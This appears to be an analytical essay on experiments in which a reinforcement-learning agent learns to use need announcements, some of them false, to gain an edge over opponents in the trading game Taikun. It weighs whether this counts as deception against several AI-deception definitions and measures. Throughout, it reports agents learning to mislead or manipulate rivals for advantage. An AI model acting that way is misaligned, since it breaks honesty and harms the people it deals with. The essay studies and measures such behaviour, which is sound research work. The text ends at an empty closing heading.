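# Measuring whether a learning agent gains from deceptive talk: rational and gullible opponents in games

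## An opponent that ignores talk and an opponent that believes it

In a trading game, a player may be able to win more often by misleading its rival about what it needs. Efstathiou and Lemon (2014), in *Learning non-cooperative dialogue behaviours*, tested whether a computer program could learn to do this in Taikun, a two-player trading game. They trained the program, called the learner here, by reinforcement learning, in which it improves by trial and error over many thousands of games. Without any talk, the learner won 49.5% of its test games against a "rational" opponent, which ignores talk. In the main experiment, it could also tell its opponent that it needed something, and it faced a "gullible" opponent, which believes such statements. It then won 59.2%, a rise of 9.67 percentage points. What that rise means depends on how the two opponents work.

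Both opponents are short, hand-written programs that do not learn. The learner wins by collecting 4 wheat and 5 rock, and the opponent by collecting 4 wheat and 5 sheep, so wheat is the only resource both need. In every round the game changes each player's stock at random (two more units of something, or one fewer), and then each player in turn may propose a one-for-one swap, which the other accepts or refuses. Neither can see what the other holds. In some of the experiments, the learner may use its turn to say "I really need wheat" (or rock, or sheep) instead of proposing a swap. The value of this announcement depends entirely on how the opponent's program responds to it.

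### The rational opponent's rules

The rational opponent considers only its own goal when it proposes swaps. It never asks for rock. If it has a rock, it offers it for wheat or sheep, whichever it still needs. If it has no rock, it offers wheat or sheep only when it has a surplus (more than its goal requires), and asks for the other if it needs it. When replying to offers, it never accepts rock, but it will trade a rock for wheat or sheep it needs, and surplus wheat for sheep it needs or the reverse. *Reinforcement Learning for Trading Dialogue Agents in Non-Cooperative Negotiations* (Efstathiou, 2016), the thesis that reruns and extends these experiments, also describes an earlier version without the surplus rules. That version could give away only rock, and Efstathiou rates it the easier of the two to beat.

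Of the learner's six possible swaps, the two that offer rock always fail, so proposing either has the same effect as passing. The two that offer sheep or wheat for rock succeed if the opponent has a rock and still needs what it would receive. Swaps between wheat and sheep succeed only when the opponent has a surplus of what it gives up. To get wheat for a sheep, for example, the learner needs an opponent with at least 5 wheat and fewer than 5 sheep. Oddly, the opponent gives away rock most readily, even though the learner cannot win without it, and no rule makes the opponent withhold rock from a player that has asked for it six times in a row.

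Efstathiou and Lemon call this a strong strategy. In support, they report that it beats a player that moves at random in 66% of games and loses in 32%, and that the learner needs about 100,000 training games before it wins more often than the opponent does.

The 66% sets a low bar, since a random player agrees to bad trades as readily as to good ones. The 100,000 depends on the learner as much as on the opponent. Efstathiou reports about 350,000 games for an older learning algorithm facing the same rules, and *Learning non-cooperative behaviour for dialogue agents*, a short companion paper by Efstathiou and Lemon, puts the figure at about 400,000. The learner also has handicaps that the opponent does not. It has to discover its goal through the reward for reaching it, whereas the opponent's goal is written into its rules. The learner also tracks only its own stock and whose turn it is, so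 it accepts or rejects the opponent's proposed swaps without any record of what they were.

Efstathiou reports that when the learner may make announcements and the opponent believes them, the newer algorithm needs about 10,000 games to pull ahead and the older one about 35,000. Both figures are a tenth of the earlier ones, with the learner's handicaps unchanged.

### What "rational" means here

The "rational" opponent in this experiment follows common-sense rules for collecting wheat and sheep. In game theory the word has a stronger meaning, and one might expect it to describe a player who follows a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that nobody could do better by changing only their own. The opponent's rules were not derived from an equilibrium.

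Efstathiou suggests that the policy (the rule for choosing moves) that the learner settled on against the earlier version might be part of a Nash equilibrium, because the learner kept arriving at the same one. This shows at most that the learner's policy is a best reply to the rules. In an equilibrium, the rules must also be a best reply to the learner's policy, which the experiments don't test because the rules are fixed and only the learner adapts.

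The rational opponent also doesn't reason about why the learner speaks. A player that did would notice that a rival has no obvious motive for revealing its true needs, conclude that announcements carry little or no information, and ignore them. The rational opponent ignores them only because its rules don't use them. A reasoning player could also discount everything the learner announced and still infer, from a series of proposals asking for rock, that the learner wanted rock. The rational opponent infers nothing from proposals. "Rational" here means only that the opponent pursues its goal and ignores announcements, so "strict", the thesis's other name for it, is arguably better.

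### The gullible opponent's arithmetic

The gullible opponent starts from the same rules and adds three numbers that represent its willingness to give wheat, rock and sheep. Efstathiou initially sets each at 33.3%. An announcement lowers the number for the resource it names by 5 percentage points and raises each of the other two by 2.5. These changes accumulate during a game. In the version that matches the 2014 paper, all three numbers return to 33.3% when the game ends; the earlier version had no reset.

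Suppose the learner says "I really need rock" twice. The first announcement takes rock from 33.3% to 28.3% and puts wheat and sheep at 35.8% each. The second takes rock to 23.3% and the other two to 38.3%. In general, after $N$ announcements of which $n_i$ named resource $i$, the willingness to give that resource is

$$w_i = 33.3 + 2.5N - 7.5n_i$$

| Announcements so far | Wheat | Rock | Sheep |
|---|---|---|---|
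| None | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Rock | 35.8% | 28.3% | 35.8% |
| Rock, rock | 38.3% | 23.3% | 38.3% |
| One of each | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Rock four times, wheat three times | 28.3% | 20.8% | 50.8% |

The last row is close to an ordinary game. By Efstathiou and Lemon's counts, the trained learner announced rock a little over four times and wheat about three and a half times per test game, on average. The small steps therefore add up to an opponent more than twice as willing to give sheep as to give rock. Efstathiou chose small steps on purpose, and remarks that steps of 30 points would have made the results more extreme.

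The formula also shows how little the opponent does with what it hears. Order makes no difference. A learner that announces a need for all three resources in turn has contradicted itself, or at any rate has told the opponent nothing, and the numbers simply return to where they began. The opponent never checks an announcement against the trades that follow it, so the learner can claim to need wheat and offer wheat for rock on its next turn at no cost. (Opponents that do check, and punish, come into the later experiments.)

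### What the sources leave open

It is much less clear how these three numbers combine with the rules. Efstathiou and Lemon write that the gullible opponent keeps the strict rules and is also susceptible to announcements. If that means the rules determine which trades are allowed and the weights only determine how eagerly the opponent makes them, then "I really need rock" ought to be a poor move. The learner would get the rock it wants more slowly and gain almost nothing in return, because the rules forbid the opponent from giving away wheat or sheep except from a surplus. Yet the learner made this announcement more than any other, and Efstathiou and Lemon explain its success by the sheep and wheat it brought in. So the weights must at least sometimes override the rules on what to give.

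The learner's announcements don't override all of the opponent's rules. Efstathiou and Lemon discuss a variant of the gullible opponent that stops trading once it catches the learner out, and note that it "mostly" rejects offers of rock because it still follows its rules. In another passage, on the difficulty of learning against an opponent whose behaviour shifts, Efstathiou describes a player that begins with the strict rules and switches to withholding when an announcement comes. Such a switch would explain why an opponent described as equally willing to give all three resources starts the game by refusing to give sheep it needs, but not why the rule against taking rock still applies after the switch.

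A second ambiguity may matter more. In one place Efstathiou writes that the opponent performs the actions with the highest weights. In another the weights are probabilities, and an announcement makes the opponent "slightly less likely" to give the named resource. Under the probability reading, a single "I really need rock" cuts the chance of giving rock from about 33% to 28%, which the learner might barely notice. If the opponent always picks the highest weight, the same announcement stops it from giving rock at all, and a step of 5 points has the same effect as a step of 30. Efstathiou's remark that larger steps would have produced more extreme results fits the probability reading better. Even under that reading, the opponent needs a rule for turning a weight such as 23.3% into a yes-or-no reply to a proposal, and neither the paper nor the thesis gives one. Neither gives a minimum weight,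 though seven announcements of rock in a row would push its weight to −1.7%.

The descriptions also differ in smaller ways. In their companion paper, Efstathiou and Lemon write that the opponent "might believe" announcements, while in the thesis announcements always have an effect. The 2014 paper opens with an invented exchange in which one player hears its rival claim to need rock, then offers wheat and asks for rock. Under its rules, Taikun's opponent would never ask for rock. Efstathiou's appendix prints pseudocode for the learner but not for the opponent, so anyone rebuilding the experiment has to make these choices themselves, and their choices could considerably change the measured gain from talk.

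### Believing is one assumption, withholding is another

The label "gullible" covers two independent assumptions. The opponent believes the learner's statement "I really need rock", and it responds by keeping rock from the learner.

If the opponent believed the learner and tried to help, the signs in the update rule would flip. Two announcements of rock would raise its willingness to give rock to 43.3% and lower its willingness to give wheat and sheep to 28.3% each. The learner needs rock and wheat, so it would do best to ask for them honestly. Against the opponent that Efstathiou and Lemon built, an honest request for rock makes rock harder to get and wheat and sheep easier to get. The learner would therefore learn opposite lessons from two opponents that both believe it. An opponent that believed the opposite of whatever it heard, and then withheld what it thought the learner needed, would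 behave exactly like the helpful one. The learner encounters only the rule that turns its words into trades, and training fits its talk to that rule. A result against Efstathiou and Lemon's opponent therefore applies to credulous rivals, but not to credulous listeners in general, many of whom would be trying to help.

It is hard to defend the part of the belief that makes the opponent more willing to give away wheat and sheep after hearing that the speaker needs rock. Efstathiou and Lemon appeal to scalar implicature, the inference by which "I have repaired some of your bicycle" suggests "not all of it". They argue that "I really need sheep" can similarly imply that the speaker doesn't really need the other two resources, given that both players know there are three resources and that winning takes more than one. But if winning takes more than one resource, a player that needs sheep must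 also need wheat or rock. A listener who accepted the announcement and knew the rules would conclude that one of the other two was also dangerous to give away, without knowing which.

The Taikun opponent's credulity is also limited to three sentences. When the learner proposes wheat for rock, it reveals that it wants rock about as plainly as an announcement would, yet the opponent's weights don't change. Efstathiou and Lemon (2015), in *Learning non-cooperative dialogue policies to beat opponent models*, later described the opponents of this period as having "a very simple opponent model". Efstathiou's thesis replaces them, in a trading game based on the board game Catan, with an opponent that draws inferences from every proposal. Asking for one unit of a resource lowers this opponent's willingness to give it by 4 points (6 for two units), and offering a resource raises its willingness to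 give that resource by 4. The Taikun opponent responds to what the learner claims and ignores what it does, which is nearly the opposite of how a wary trader would behave.

### Is it reasonable to be this gullible?

Efstathiou gives four reasons why a player might act this way. The opponent may be trusting, through familiarity or friendship. It may have to choose between pursuing its own goal and blocking the learner's, and choose to block. In a later study, half of the handful of people who answered a question about this dilemma reported facing it. Listeners also tend to interpret what they hear as cooperative, an idea Efstathiou takes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people learn this habit in childhood and keep it. Finally, players that hinder their rivals have already proved useful in another competitive game, the card game Machiavelli.

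Trust and Grice's habit are reasons for the opponent to believe the learner, while the dilemma and the card game are reasons to withhold what the learner wants. These reasons are hard to reconcile, since someone who believes you out of friendship does not usually then deny you rock. Efstathiou has a reply in the linguist Salvatore Attardo's distinction between cooperating so that the words are understood and cooperating so that the speaker gets what they want. A rival can do the first and refuse the second. That makes the combination coherent, but the opponent still behaves oddly, because it takes the rivalry into account when deciding how to respond and ignores it when deciding whether to believe the learner.

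Efstathiou and Lemon tested the withholding half by building three further opponents, each of which always refuses to give one particular resource, whatever the learner says or does. They trained the learner against each opponent for 1.5 million games, without announcements, and then ran 20,000 test games. They argue that if a permanent boycott does about as well as the rational rules, an opponent that starts a boycott when it hears an announcement has "a rational reason to become gullible".

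| Resource the opponent never gives | Who needs it | Learner wins | Opponent wins | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | Both | 50.0% | 47.9% | 2.1% |
| Rock | Learner only | 53.4% | 44.5% | 2.1% |
| Sheep | Opponent only | 62.2% | 35.1% | 2.7% |

For comparison, the same kind of learner wins 49.5% of its games against the rational opponent and loses 45.6%. Wheat is the best case for the argument, but the sources differ on whether its result is significant. The 2014 paper's table marks the learner's 50.0% as a significant improvement on the 49.5%. In the thesis, Efstathiou removes the mark and reports the test, which compares 10,003 wins with 9,900, in 20,000 games each, and gives a p-value of 0.30. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about three times in ten. The thesis is correct, since the standard calculation from those counts gives the same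 p-value. The correction helps the argument, which needs the boycott to be no worse for the opponent than the rules.

The opponent wins more often when it boycotts wheat than when it follows the rational rules, 47.9% of games against 45.6%. Over 20,000 test games, a gap of that size is well beyond chance. This can be read as evidence for withholding wheat. It also counts slightly against the rational rules, which are the strong strategy, because the wheat boycotter, like the other two boycotting opponents, acts at random on the two resources it doesn't withhold.

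Another explanation is that the boycott mostly reduces trading. Efstathiou observes that when a different opponent refuses to trade after catching a deception, both players move towards 50%, because random changes in stock then decide the game. An opponent that never gives wheat removes one of the main reasons to trade. If that explains the near-even score, the result shows that the learner's advantage comes from trading, but it is little evidence on whether it is wise to react to what a rival says it needs. The published comparison changes both the trading rules and the boycott, so separating the explanations would take one opponent that trades at random with no boycott and another that keeps the rational rules but adds a boycott.

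Efstathiou and Lemon describe withholding rock as potentially as effective as the rational rules, but by their own test the learner's 53.4% when rock is withheld is significantly above its 49.5% under the rational rules. Its lead over the opponent also grows from about 4 points to about 9. They also report similar results when both players have the same target for their goal resources, so the unequal targets are probably not the cause.

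The argument fails for sheep, where the learner wins 62.2% of games, more than it wins against the gullible opponent itself. The rational rules already prevent the opponent from giving up sheep unless it has a surplus, so a boycott adds almost no protection, and acting at random on the rest means handing over the wheat and rock that the learner needs. Efstathiou and Lemon report the figure but leave sheep out of their conclusion. Yet "I really need sheep" is the only one of the three announcements that is false when the learner makes it. Their evidence suggests that withholding what a rival truly needs is tolerable but that a player does badly by withholding what a rival only pretends to need, which is the case a test of gullibility is supposed to examine.

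Even for wheat and rock, the experiment covers only part of what the gullible opponent does. Each announcement makes that opponent stingier with one resource and more generous with the other two. The learner can gain because of this extra generosity, which results from keeping the total of the three weights constant. A player could believe "I really need rock" and keep its rock while staying just as careful with its wheat and sheep, since the case for boycotts gives it no reason to be more generous with them.

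The boycotting opponents also fix their target in advance, whereas the gullible opponent lets the learner choose and change the target several times a game. A policy that does tolerably well on average can do badly when a rival steers it. The opponent wins 45.6% of games when it ignores the learner's talk and 39.8% when it believes it. The learner had 1.5 million games of practice on this one listener, so an opponent meeting a stranger for a single game might reasonably expect a smaller drop.

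## Whether the learned announcements were deceptive

In the main experiment, with the gullible opponent listening, the learner made 156,115 announcements over 20,000 test games. It announced a need for rock 87,123 times, for wheat 68,974 times and for sheep 18 times. The learner wins by collecting wheat and rock, so all but 18 announcements named a resource required to win.

Efstathiou and Lemon still describe the learner as deceiving its opponent. They call only the sheep announcement a "lie" and write that the other two deceive "by hiding information". This is a strange description of a player that keeps telling its rival about its own needs, since silence would hide more. They argue that naming one need conceals the other.

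### What "I really need rock" implies

The argument depends on scalar implicature, in which listeners take a speaker's choice of a weaker statement to mean that a stronger one is false. Here the stronger statement is "I really need rock and wheat". A listener who expects the learner to be forthcoming, and hears only about rock, concludes that it doesn't need wheat or, by the same reasoning, sheep.

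| Announcement | Literal claim | Implied claim that it doesn't need the other two |
|---|---|---|
| "I really need wheat" | True | False of rock, true of sheep |
| "I really need rock" | True | False of wheat, true of sheep |
| "I really need sheep" | False | False of wheat, false of rock |

Each wheat or rock announcement, taken alone, is a true statement with a half-false implication. That is a familiar way to mislead people, and if the learner made one announcement per game, Efstathiou and Lemon would have a good case.

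But the learner makes nearly eight per game, divided between rock and wheat. A listener who has heard both announcements can't go on inferring from "I really need rock" that the learner has no use for wheat. Together the two announcements name exactly the learner's goal. (The learner may have stuck to one phrase in some games. The published counts are totals, so they don't rule this out.)

On a weaker reading, "I really need rock" implies only that rock is the learner's most urgent need. Whether that is true depends on what the learner holds. If it has four wheat and one rock, both the announcement and the implication are true. But if it already has four wheat, "I really need wheat" is arguably false, although it is counted as true. Neither the paper nor the thesis reports what the learner held when it spoke.

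The opponent's reaction fits the view that the announcements weren't deceptive better than one might expect. After a typical mixture of announcements, it guards rock most closely, then wheat, then sheep, which correctly reflects what the learner needs. Efstathiou and Lemon report that the announcements bring the learner mainly sheep, which it then offers back for rock. The opponent is right that the learner doesn't need sheep, but it wrongly assumes that whatever its rival doesn't need is safe to give away, so it loses by giving up sheep that it needs itself.

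### Runs in which the learner asked for sheep

Other runs did produce many false announcements. The table gives the counts from 20,000 test games, except for the run with 35,000 training games, which had 2,000 test games. Two of the opponents can detect announcements, with a probability that rises each time the learner makes one. After detecting one, they either stop trading or win the game outright.

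| Opponent | Training games | Wheat | Rock | Sheep | Share naming sheep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gullible, earlier version | 3.5 million | 44,321 | 60,827 | 52,017 | 33% |
| Gullible, main experiment | 1.5 million | 68,974 | 87,123 | 18 | 0.01% |
| Stops trading on detection | 35,000 | 7,200 | 7,577 | 548 | 4% |
| Stops trading on detection | 150,000 | 19,826 | 31,755 | 26,807 | 34% |
| Wins on detection | 350,000 | 4 | 7 | 19,435 | 99.9% |
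| Wins on detection | 1.5 million | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

The learner's 52,017 sheep announcements in the earlier version are weak evidence that it learned to lie. They make up 11.35% of its moves, and a player choosing at random among the ten available moves would make this announcement at least 10% of the time. Efstathiou also plotted the three announcements over training and found that only rock became more frequent. In a repeat of the run, the learner did favour sheep over rock, and Efstathiou concludes from this that it "learnt how to lie", but the thesis gives no counts for the repeat.

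The run with 19,435 sheep announcements is much better evidence. The learner spoke about once per game and almost always falsely. The opponent's update rule plausibly explains this, because "I really need sheep" is the only single announcement that makes both wheat and rock easier to get. Efstathiou and Lemon observe that wheat and rock were what the learner went on to accept. However, the learner was still losing most of its games at that stage, and it stopped making announcements when Efstathiou extended training to 1.5 million games.

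Against the opponent that stops trading, the learner made more false announcements with longer training. I don't think these results show a general tendency towards honesty or lying. The learner used whichever phrases had been rewarded so far, and which ones were rewarded depended on the opponent's penalty and on how far training had gone.

### Definitions based on words, beliefs and intentions

Even with the counts settled, whether the announcements were deceptive depends on the definition of deception, and Efstathiou's thesis contains several. In its introduction, manipulation includes both deception, meaning lies, and persuasion, which can work by repeating the truth. The main experiment would then be a case of persuasion. Later, Efstathiou follows Attardo's distinction and counts an utterance as deceptive if its meaning is clear but its purpose is uncooperative, which makes every announcement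 deceptive. This definition is too broad on its own because, as Efstathiou acknowledges, an ordinary trade proposal also has a clear meaning and a selfish purpose.

The experiments on detecting contradictions use a third standard, which counts "I really need wheat" as a lie if the learner then agrees to give wheat away. By this standard, a statement about a resource in the learner's goal can still be a lie. The learner in the main experiment proposed wheat for rock 46,028 times, so it may have told many such lies.

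False statements are also hard to count when players' intentions are unknown. In a collection of human Catan games, Efstathiou found that 11 of 2,512 trading turns contained an offer of a resource the player did not hold. The count left out requests for resources the player did not want, because the logs don't record what players intended. In Taikun, by contrast, the learner's goal is known.

Much of the recent literature on AI defines deception by its effect on the listener. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define it as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), refers to false beliefs that secure an outcome that benefits the system. Neither definition requires the speaker to say anything false.

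*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a measurement called belief misalignment. The researchers list the relevant facts, compare the listener's beliefs with them before and after the conversation, and divide the change in total error by the number of the speaker's utterances. A positive result means that the conversation left the listener further from the truth. They tested the measure on conversations between language models in four settings, such as a seller describing a house to a buyer. Twenty people rated 60 of the conversations for deceptiveness. Belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.79, compared with 0.61 for a count of false statements. The sample is small, but the result suggests that people judge deception at least partly by what the listener ends up believing.

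The measure needs a listener with beliefs, and Taikun's opponent has only its three numbers for willingness to give. Suppose, though, that its reluctance to give a resource stands for its belief that the learner needs it. A willingness of 33.3% then becomes a belief of 66.7%. This is a sensible starting point for a player who knows only that its rival needs two of the three resources. Writing $w$ for willingness as a fraction, the total error about the learner's needs is

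$$E = w_{\text{wheat}} + w_{\text{rock}} + (1 - w_{\text{sheep}}) = 2(1 - w_{\text{sheep}})$$

where the last step uses the fact that the three numbers add up to 1. Each announcement of wheat or rock raises $w_{\text{sheep}}$ by 0.025 and so reduces the error by 0.05. Each announcement of sheep increases it by 0.10. The opponent begins with an error of 1.33, and after four announcements of rock and three of wheat it is down to 0.98. By this measure, the learner in the main experiment was informing its opponent.

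The total sometimes hides an error about one resource. For example, if the learner has announced only rock, the opponent has become slightly more wrong about wheat. This happens whenever fewer than a third of the announcements so far name wheat. Across the main experiment 44% of them did, so the opponent would usually have been misled about wheat for only part of a game, if at all.

Abdulhai and colleagues also describe a "naïve" listener, which treats whatever the speaker states as very probably true. This listener has no rule for inferring anything from what the speaker leaves out, so it would miss the implicature that Efstathiou and Lemon rely on. Of the 156,115 announcements, only the 18 about sheep would mislead it about the learner's goal.

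Other definitions also require intention. Abdulhai and colleagues note in their review of the philosophical literature that some philosophers exclude inadvertent deception, while others include cases where someone lets a false belief continue. Ward and three colleagues proposed a definition for AI systems that requires intention, which Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) restate and test in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. Under this definition, a speaker deceives a listener about a proposition if the speaker intentionally causes the listener's decision, the listener falsely believes the proposition, and the speaker does not believe it.

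Sahbane and colleagues define belief and intention through behaviour. In their example, a player is strong nine times in ten and weak otherwise. The player can defend or retreat while a rival watches, and the rival wants to attack only if the player is weak. The player's best policy is to defend every time. When a weak player defends, the rival holds back, as it would if it knew the player was strong. If it knew the player was weak, it would attack. By this definition, the rival therefore believes that the player is strong. The weak player would rather retreat if the rival were going to hold back anyway, so it defends in order to make the rival hold back.

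The learner in Taikun plausibly meets the condition on intention, because if the opponent were going to hand over its sheep regardless, the learner would do better to spend its turn proposing a trade. The condition on the opponent's belief is harder to test. We have to ask how the opponent would act if it saw the learner's true goal, and its program has no rule for that. If we add the obvious rule, that the opponent withholds what the learner needs, it would guard wheat and rock and give up sheep more readily. The opponent already does this after the main experiment's usual mixture of announcements, so it has essentially no false belief in that case. After "I really need sheep" it does the opposite, so the learner has deceived it. The definition based on intention and the measure based on belief therefore lead to much the same conclusion.

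### If the phrases were arbitrary signals

All of this relies on the literal meaning of the English sentences, which the learner does not use. To the learner, the three announcements are just moves 8, 9 and 10. Efstathiou programmed the opponent to react to each one, and the learner discovers by trial and error which moves tend to come before a win. Its reward depends only on whether it wins, draws or loses.

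The count of lies in this experiment depends on the choice of labels as much as on what the agent learned. If someone swapped the text of the rock and sheep announcements but the opponent still reacted to each move number in the same way, training would produce exactly the same policy and results. But the log would contain 87,123 announcements of "I really need sheep", and the share of false statements would rise from 0.01% to 56%.

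The learner also can't represent what its opponent believes. It keeps no record even of its own announcements, so it can't distinguish an opponent that has just heard "I really need rock" five times from one that has heard nothing. Efstathiou notes that it averages over the two cases. Forgetting its announcements does little harm here because the opponent never checks them for consistency.

If deceiving someone means trying, as a person would, to give them a false belief, the relabelling argument seems decisive to me, because the learner has no representation of beliefs and so can't aim to create one. But a functional account of deception doesn't require this aim. Efstathiou quotes Bond and Robinson, who define deception as "a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator". The formal definition in *AI Deception* similarly draws on animal signalling theory. A harmless fly with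 a wasp's stripes deceives birds without any idea of what they think. Sahbane and colleagues' definition is also purely behavioural, and they apply it to a speaker trained by a simple form of reinforcement learning against a listener with a fixed policy, a setup very like Taikun's.

This reply succeeds, but if the learner's understanding of the words is irrelevant, the words can't establish that it lied. A signal's meaning then has to come from how the listener responds to it and from some reason for responding that way. Birds avoid stripes because stripes usually belong to wasps. The rival in Sahbane and colleagues' game is right to trust a player that defends, because nine in ten are strong. The Taikun opponent has no comparable history of honest announcements to make its reaction worthwhile. Efstathiou supplies one from outside the game by appealing to friendship and to the habits people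 learn in conversation.

If we accept that background, the sheep announcements can still count as deceptive on a functional account. It is harder to apply that account to the main experiment, because the error calculation above uses only the opponent's reactions and the learner's goal, so swapping the labels would not change it.

### How to tell the readings apart

Anyone who had the learned policy could easily check whether the learner's announcements were true when it made them. The policy is a table with one preferred move for each situation, so they could look up whether the learner announces a need for wheat when it already holds four.

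One could test whether the announcements mislead a listener by asking the listener what it believes. *Modeling Non-Cooperative Dialogue* (Sicilia, Healy and colleagues, 2022) used a game in which one player asks yes-or-no questions to identify a secret object in a picture, and then names it. When people answered to deceive, an automated questioner named the right object in 19% of games, compared with 52.3% for similar questioners given cooperative answers. A version of Taikun could require the opponent to name the learner's two goal resources at the end of each game. If its guesses were worse after announcements of wheat and rock than after silence, Efstathiou and Lemon's description would be right. If they were better, the gain from talk would have to come from how the opponent acts on what it knows. The test needs an opponent that forms its own beliefs, such as a person. Efstathiou's questionnaire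 for human players does include a question about what the other side needed.

The Taikun learner can't be tested for a model of the opponent's beliefs, because its table has no entry for what the opponent knows. A suitable learner would need to see whether the opponent had already looked at the learner's goal. It would also need to have practised trading with opponents that had looked, but only in games without announcements. The experimenter would then allow announcements in those games too. A learner that had merely associated a phrase with receiving sheep would probably keep using it, while one that spoke to change the opponent's opinion would have a reason to stop at once.

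## How the gain changes when the opponent changes

In the main experiment, the learner wins 59.2% of games when the opponent believes its announcements, compared with 49.5% against the rational opponent. Other runs give the opponent a longer memory, let it choose not to believe an announcement, or let it catch and punish the learner. The baseline for each run is the learner's win rate without announcements against the rational opponent in the same set-up. In these runs, the learner's win rate ranges from 13 percentage points below the baseline to 38 above it.

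### An opponent that never forgets

In the earlier version of the gullible opponent, the effects of announcements carry over from game to game. Efstathiou reports that the learner won 17,740 of 20,000 test games (88.7%) against this opponent. Without announcements, the same kind of learner won 10,205 games (51.0%) against the rational opponent.

The update rule helps to explain such a large difference. The learner made nearly eight announcements per test game, and 39% of them named rock, so the opponent's willingness to give rock falls by about 3 percentage points per game and its willingness to give wheat rises by about the same amount. Willingness to give rock starts at 33.3%, so it reaches zero after about eleven of the 3.5 million training games. Efstathiou gives no limits for these numbers, so either the program stopped them somewhere or they went far outside the range of 0 to 100%.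 Either way, the learner spent most of the experiment with an opponent whose behaviour had already settled.

This changes what the win rate measures, because the learner now starts each game with an opponent already influenced by thousands of earlier games. In the main experiment, it has to spend turns influencing the opponent in every game. Training also has no good way to credit an announcement for its effect, because the reward depends on the current game and most of the effect comes in later ones.

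The opponent's generosity probably matters more than its refusal to give rock. In the later tests, an opponent that never gave rock held the learner to 53.4%, so withholding rock is unlikely to produce 88.7% by itself. The learner's replies also suggest that generosity matters more, since it accepted 67% of this opponent's proposals, compared with 16% of the rational opponent's. When an opponent gives away wheat, it also loses a resource it needs to win.

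The learner led the opponent by 11 points after 350,000 training games and by 77 after 3.5 million, with a sharp rise at around 1.5 million. Efstathiou attributes the rise to a pattern of moves that the learner had found. But the opponent's weights also changed throughout training, which could also have caused the rise.

Several other things differ between these runs and the main experiment:

- The earlier learner uses a custom algorithm that passes each result back one step at a time. The later one uses a standard algorithm, SARSA(λ), that passes it back to all the moves that led there.
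- The earlier runs last 3.5 million training games, and the later ones 1.5 million.
- In the earlier runs, players start with either zero or one of each resource. In the later ones, they always start with one.
- The earlier rational opponent is the easier one, without the surplus rules.

Without announcements, these changes make little difference, since the learner wins 51.0% in one set-up and 49.5% in the other. They may matter more when the opponent listens, so memory alone can't be assumed to explain the difference between a rise of 37.7 points and a rise of 9.7. Efstathiou also describes the published figures for the earlier runs as the best observed, so 88.7% is not an average. Repeating the main experiment without the reset would show how much memory contributes.

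### An opponent that believes but keeps a veto

Efstathiou built a third opponent for the earlier set-up, a hybrid of the rational and gullible ones. For each decision, it works out what each of those two opponents would do. If both would give the same resource or both would ask for the same one, it makes the gullible opponent's proposal. Otherwise it does nothing. It accepts the learner's proposals only if both opponents would accept them.

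The earlier rational rules only propose trading rock for wheat or rock for sheep. Suppose they choose rock for wheat, while the gullible half, after hearing some announcements, would offer sheep for wheat. Both ask for wheat, so the hybrid offers sheep for wheat. If the gullible half would instead offer sheep for rock, the two proposals have nothing in common and the hybrid makes no offer. Across all the combinations, the learner can still talk this opponent into offering wheat or sheep, but only in return for the other, so the hybrid never offers a resource it needs for one it doesn't.

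The learner won 10,137 of 20,000 games (50.7%) against the hybrid, which is not significantly different from the 51.0% baseline (p = 0.50). The hybrid believes every announcement, as the gullible opponent does, but it acts on its reaction only if its own rules allow it, and this check is enough to remove the learner's advantage.

The hybrid even does better than the rational opponent, which ignores announcements. Across three runs, the learner beat the hybrid by only 1 to 3 points, compared with about 9 points against the rational opponent. Listening to announcements may have helped the hybrid. The smaller gap may also come from less trading, since the hybrid does nothing whenever its halves disagree, and less trading tends to bring the players' scores closer together. Counting completed trades would help separate these explanations.

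### Opponents that punish talk

The next experiments use the gullible opponents that can detect announcements. When one of these opponents detects an announcement, it either stops trading or wins outright. Efstathiou and Lemon set the chance of detection at 1 in 10 for the first announcement in a game and raise it with each later one, until the opponent is certain to detect the tenth. A milder version in the thesis starts at 1 in 20 and reaches certainty at the twentieth.

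If the chance that the opponent notices rises in equal steps, a learner that keeps talking can expect to make 3.7 announcements before the opponent notices, or 5.3 in the milder version. The 2014 paper calls the rise exponential, which would raise the 3.7 to about 4.6. The learner in the main experiment makes nearly eight announcements per game, so if it talked as much here, the opponent would almost always notice. The opponent is as likely to notice a true announcement as a false one.

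| Penalty | First chance of detection | Training games | Learner wins | Opponent wins | Announcements per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no announcements | – | 1.5 million | 49.5% | 45.6% | – |
| None | – | 1.5 million | 59.2% | 39.8% | 7.8 |
| No more trade | 1 in 10 | 35,000 | 53.2% | 45.2% | 7.7 |
| No more trade | 1 in 10 | 150,000 | 50.9% | 46.3% | 3.9 |
| No more trade | 1 in 20 | 150,000 | 51.8% | 45.6% | Not given |
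| Instant loss | 1 in 10 | 350,000 | 36.1% | 61.2% | 1.0 |
| Instant loss | 1 in 10 | 1.5 million | 49.7% | 46.2% | 0 |

When the penalty is an end to trading, announcements still seem to help a little. The learner wins 50.9% of games, significantly more than in the baseline (p = 0.007). But the opponent also wins slightly more often, because there are fewer draws, so the learner's margin over the opponent rises only from 3.9 to 4.5 points, a change that could easily be due to chance. With the milder detection the margin is 6.2 points, which is better evidence of a benefit.

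*Learning to manage risks in non-cooperative dialogues* (Efstathiou and Lemon, 2014) states in its abstract that the learner can win "an additional 4.5% of games" despite the 1-in-10 risk. That figure matches the learner's margin over its opponent (50.86% minus 46.33%). The learner's gain over the baseline is less than a third of that margin.

Efstathiou and Lemon also conclude that the learner learned to balance the benefits of announcements against the risk of exposure. The counts give little support to this. After 35,000 training games, it made about as many announcements per game as the learner that faced no risk. After 150,000, it made half as many, but its games were shorter, at about 15 rounds instead of 27, so it still spent 27% of its turns on announcements, compared with 29% when there was no penalty.

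The learner is poorly equipped to strike a balance anyway, because it keeps no record of its announcements and can't see whether the opponent has stopped trading. It probably made some announcements to an opponent that was no longer listening.

The learner can talk this freely and still win about half its games because the penalty is mild. Ending trade hurts both players, and the learner keeps what it has already gained. The 53.2% from the shortest run is higher than the later results, but it comes from only 2,000 test games, so its margin of error is about 2 points either way.

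### What a short training run hides

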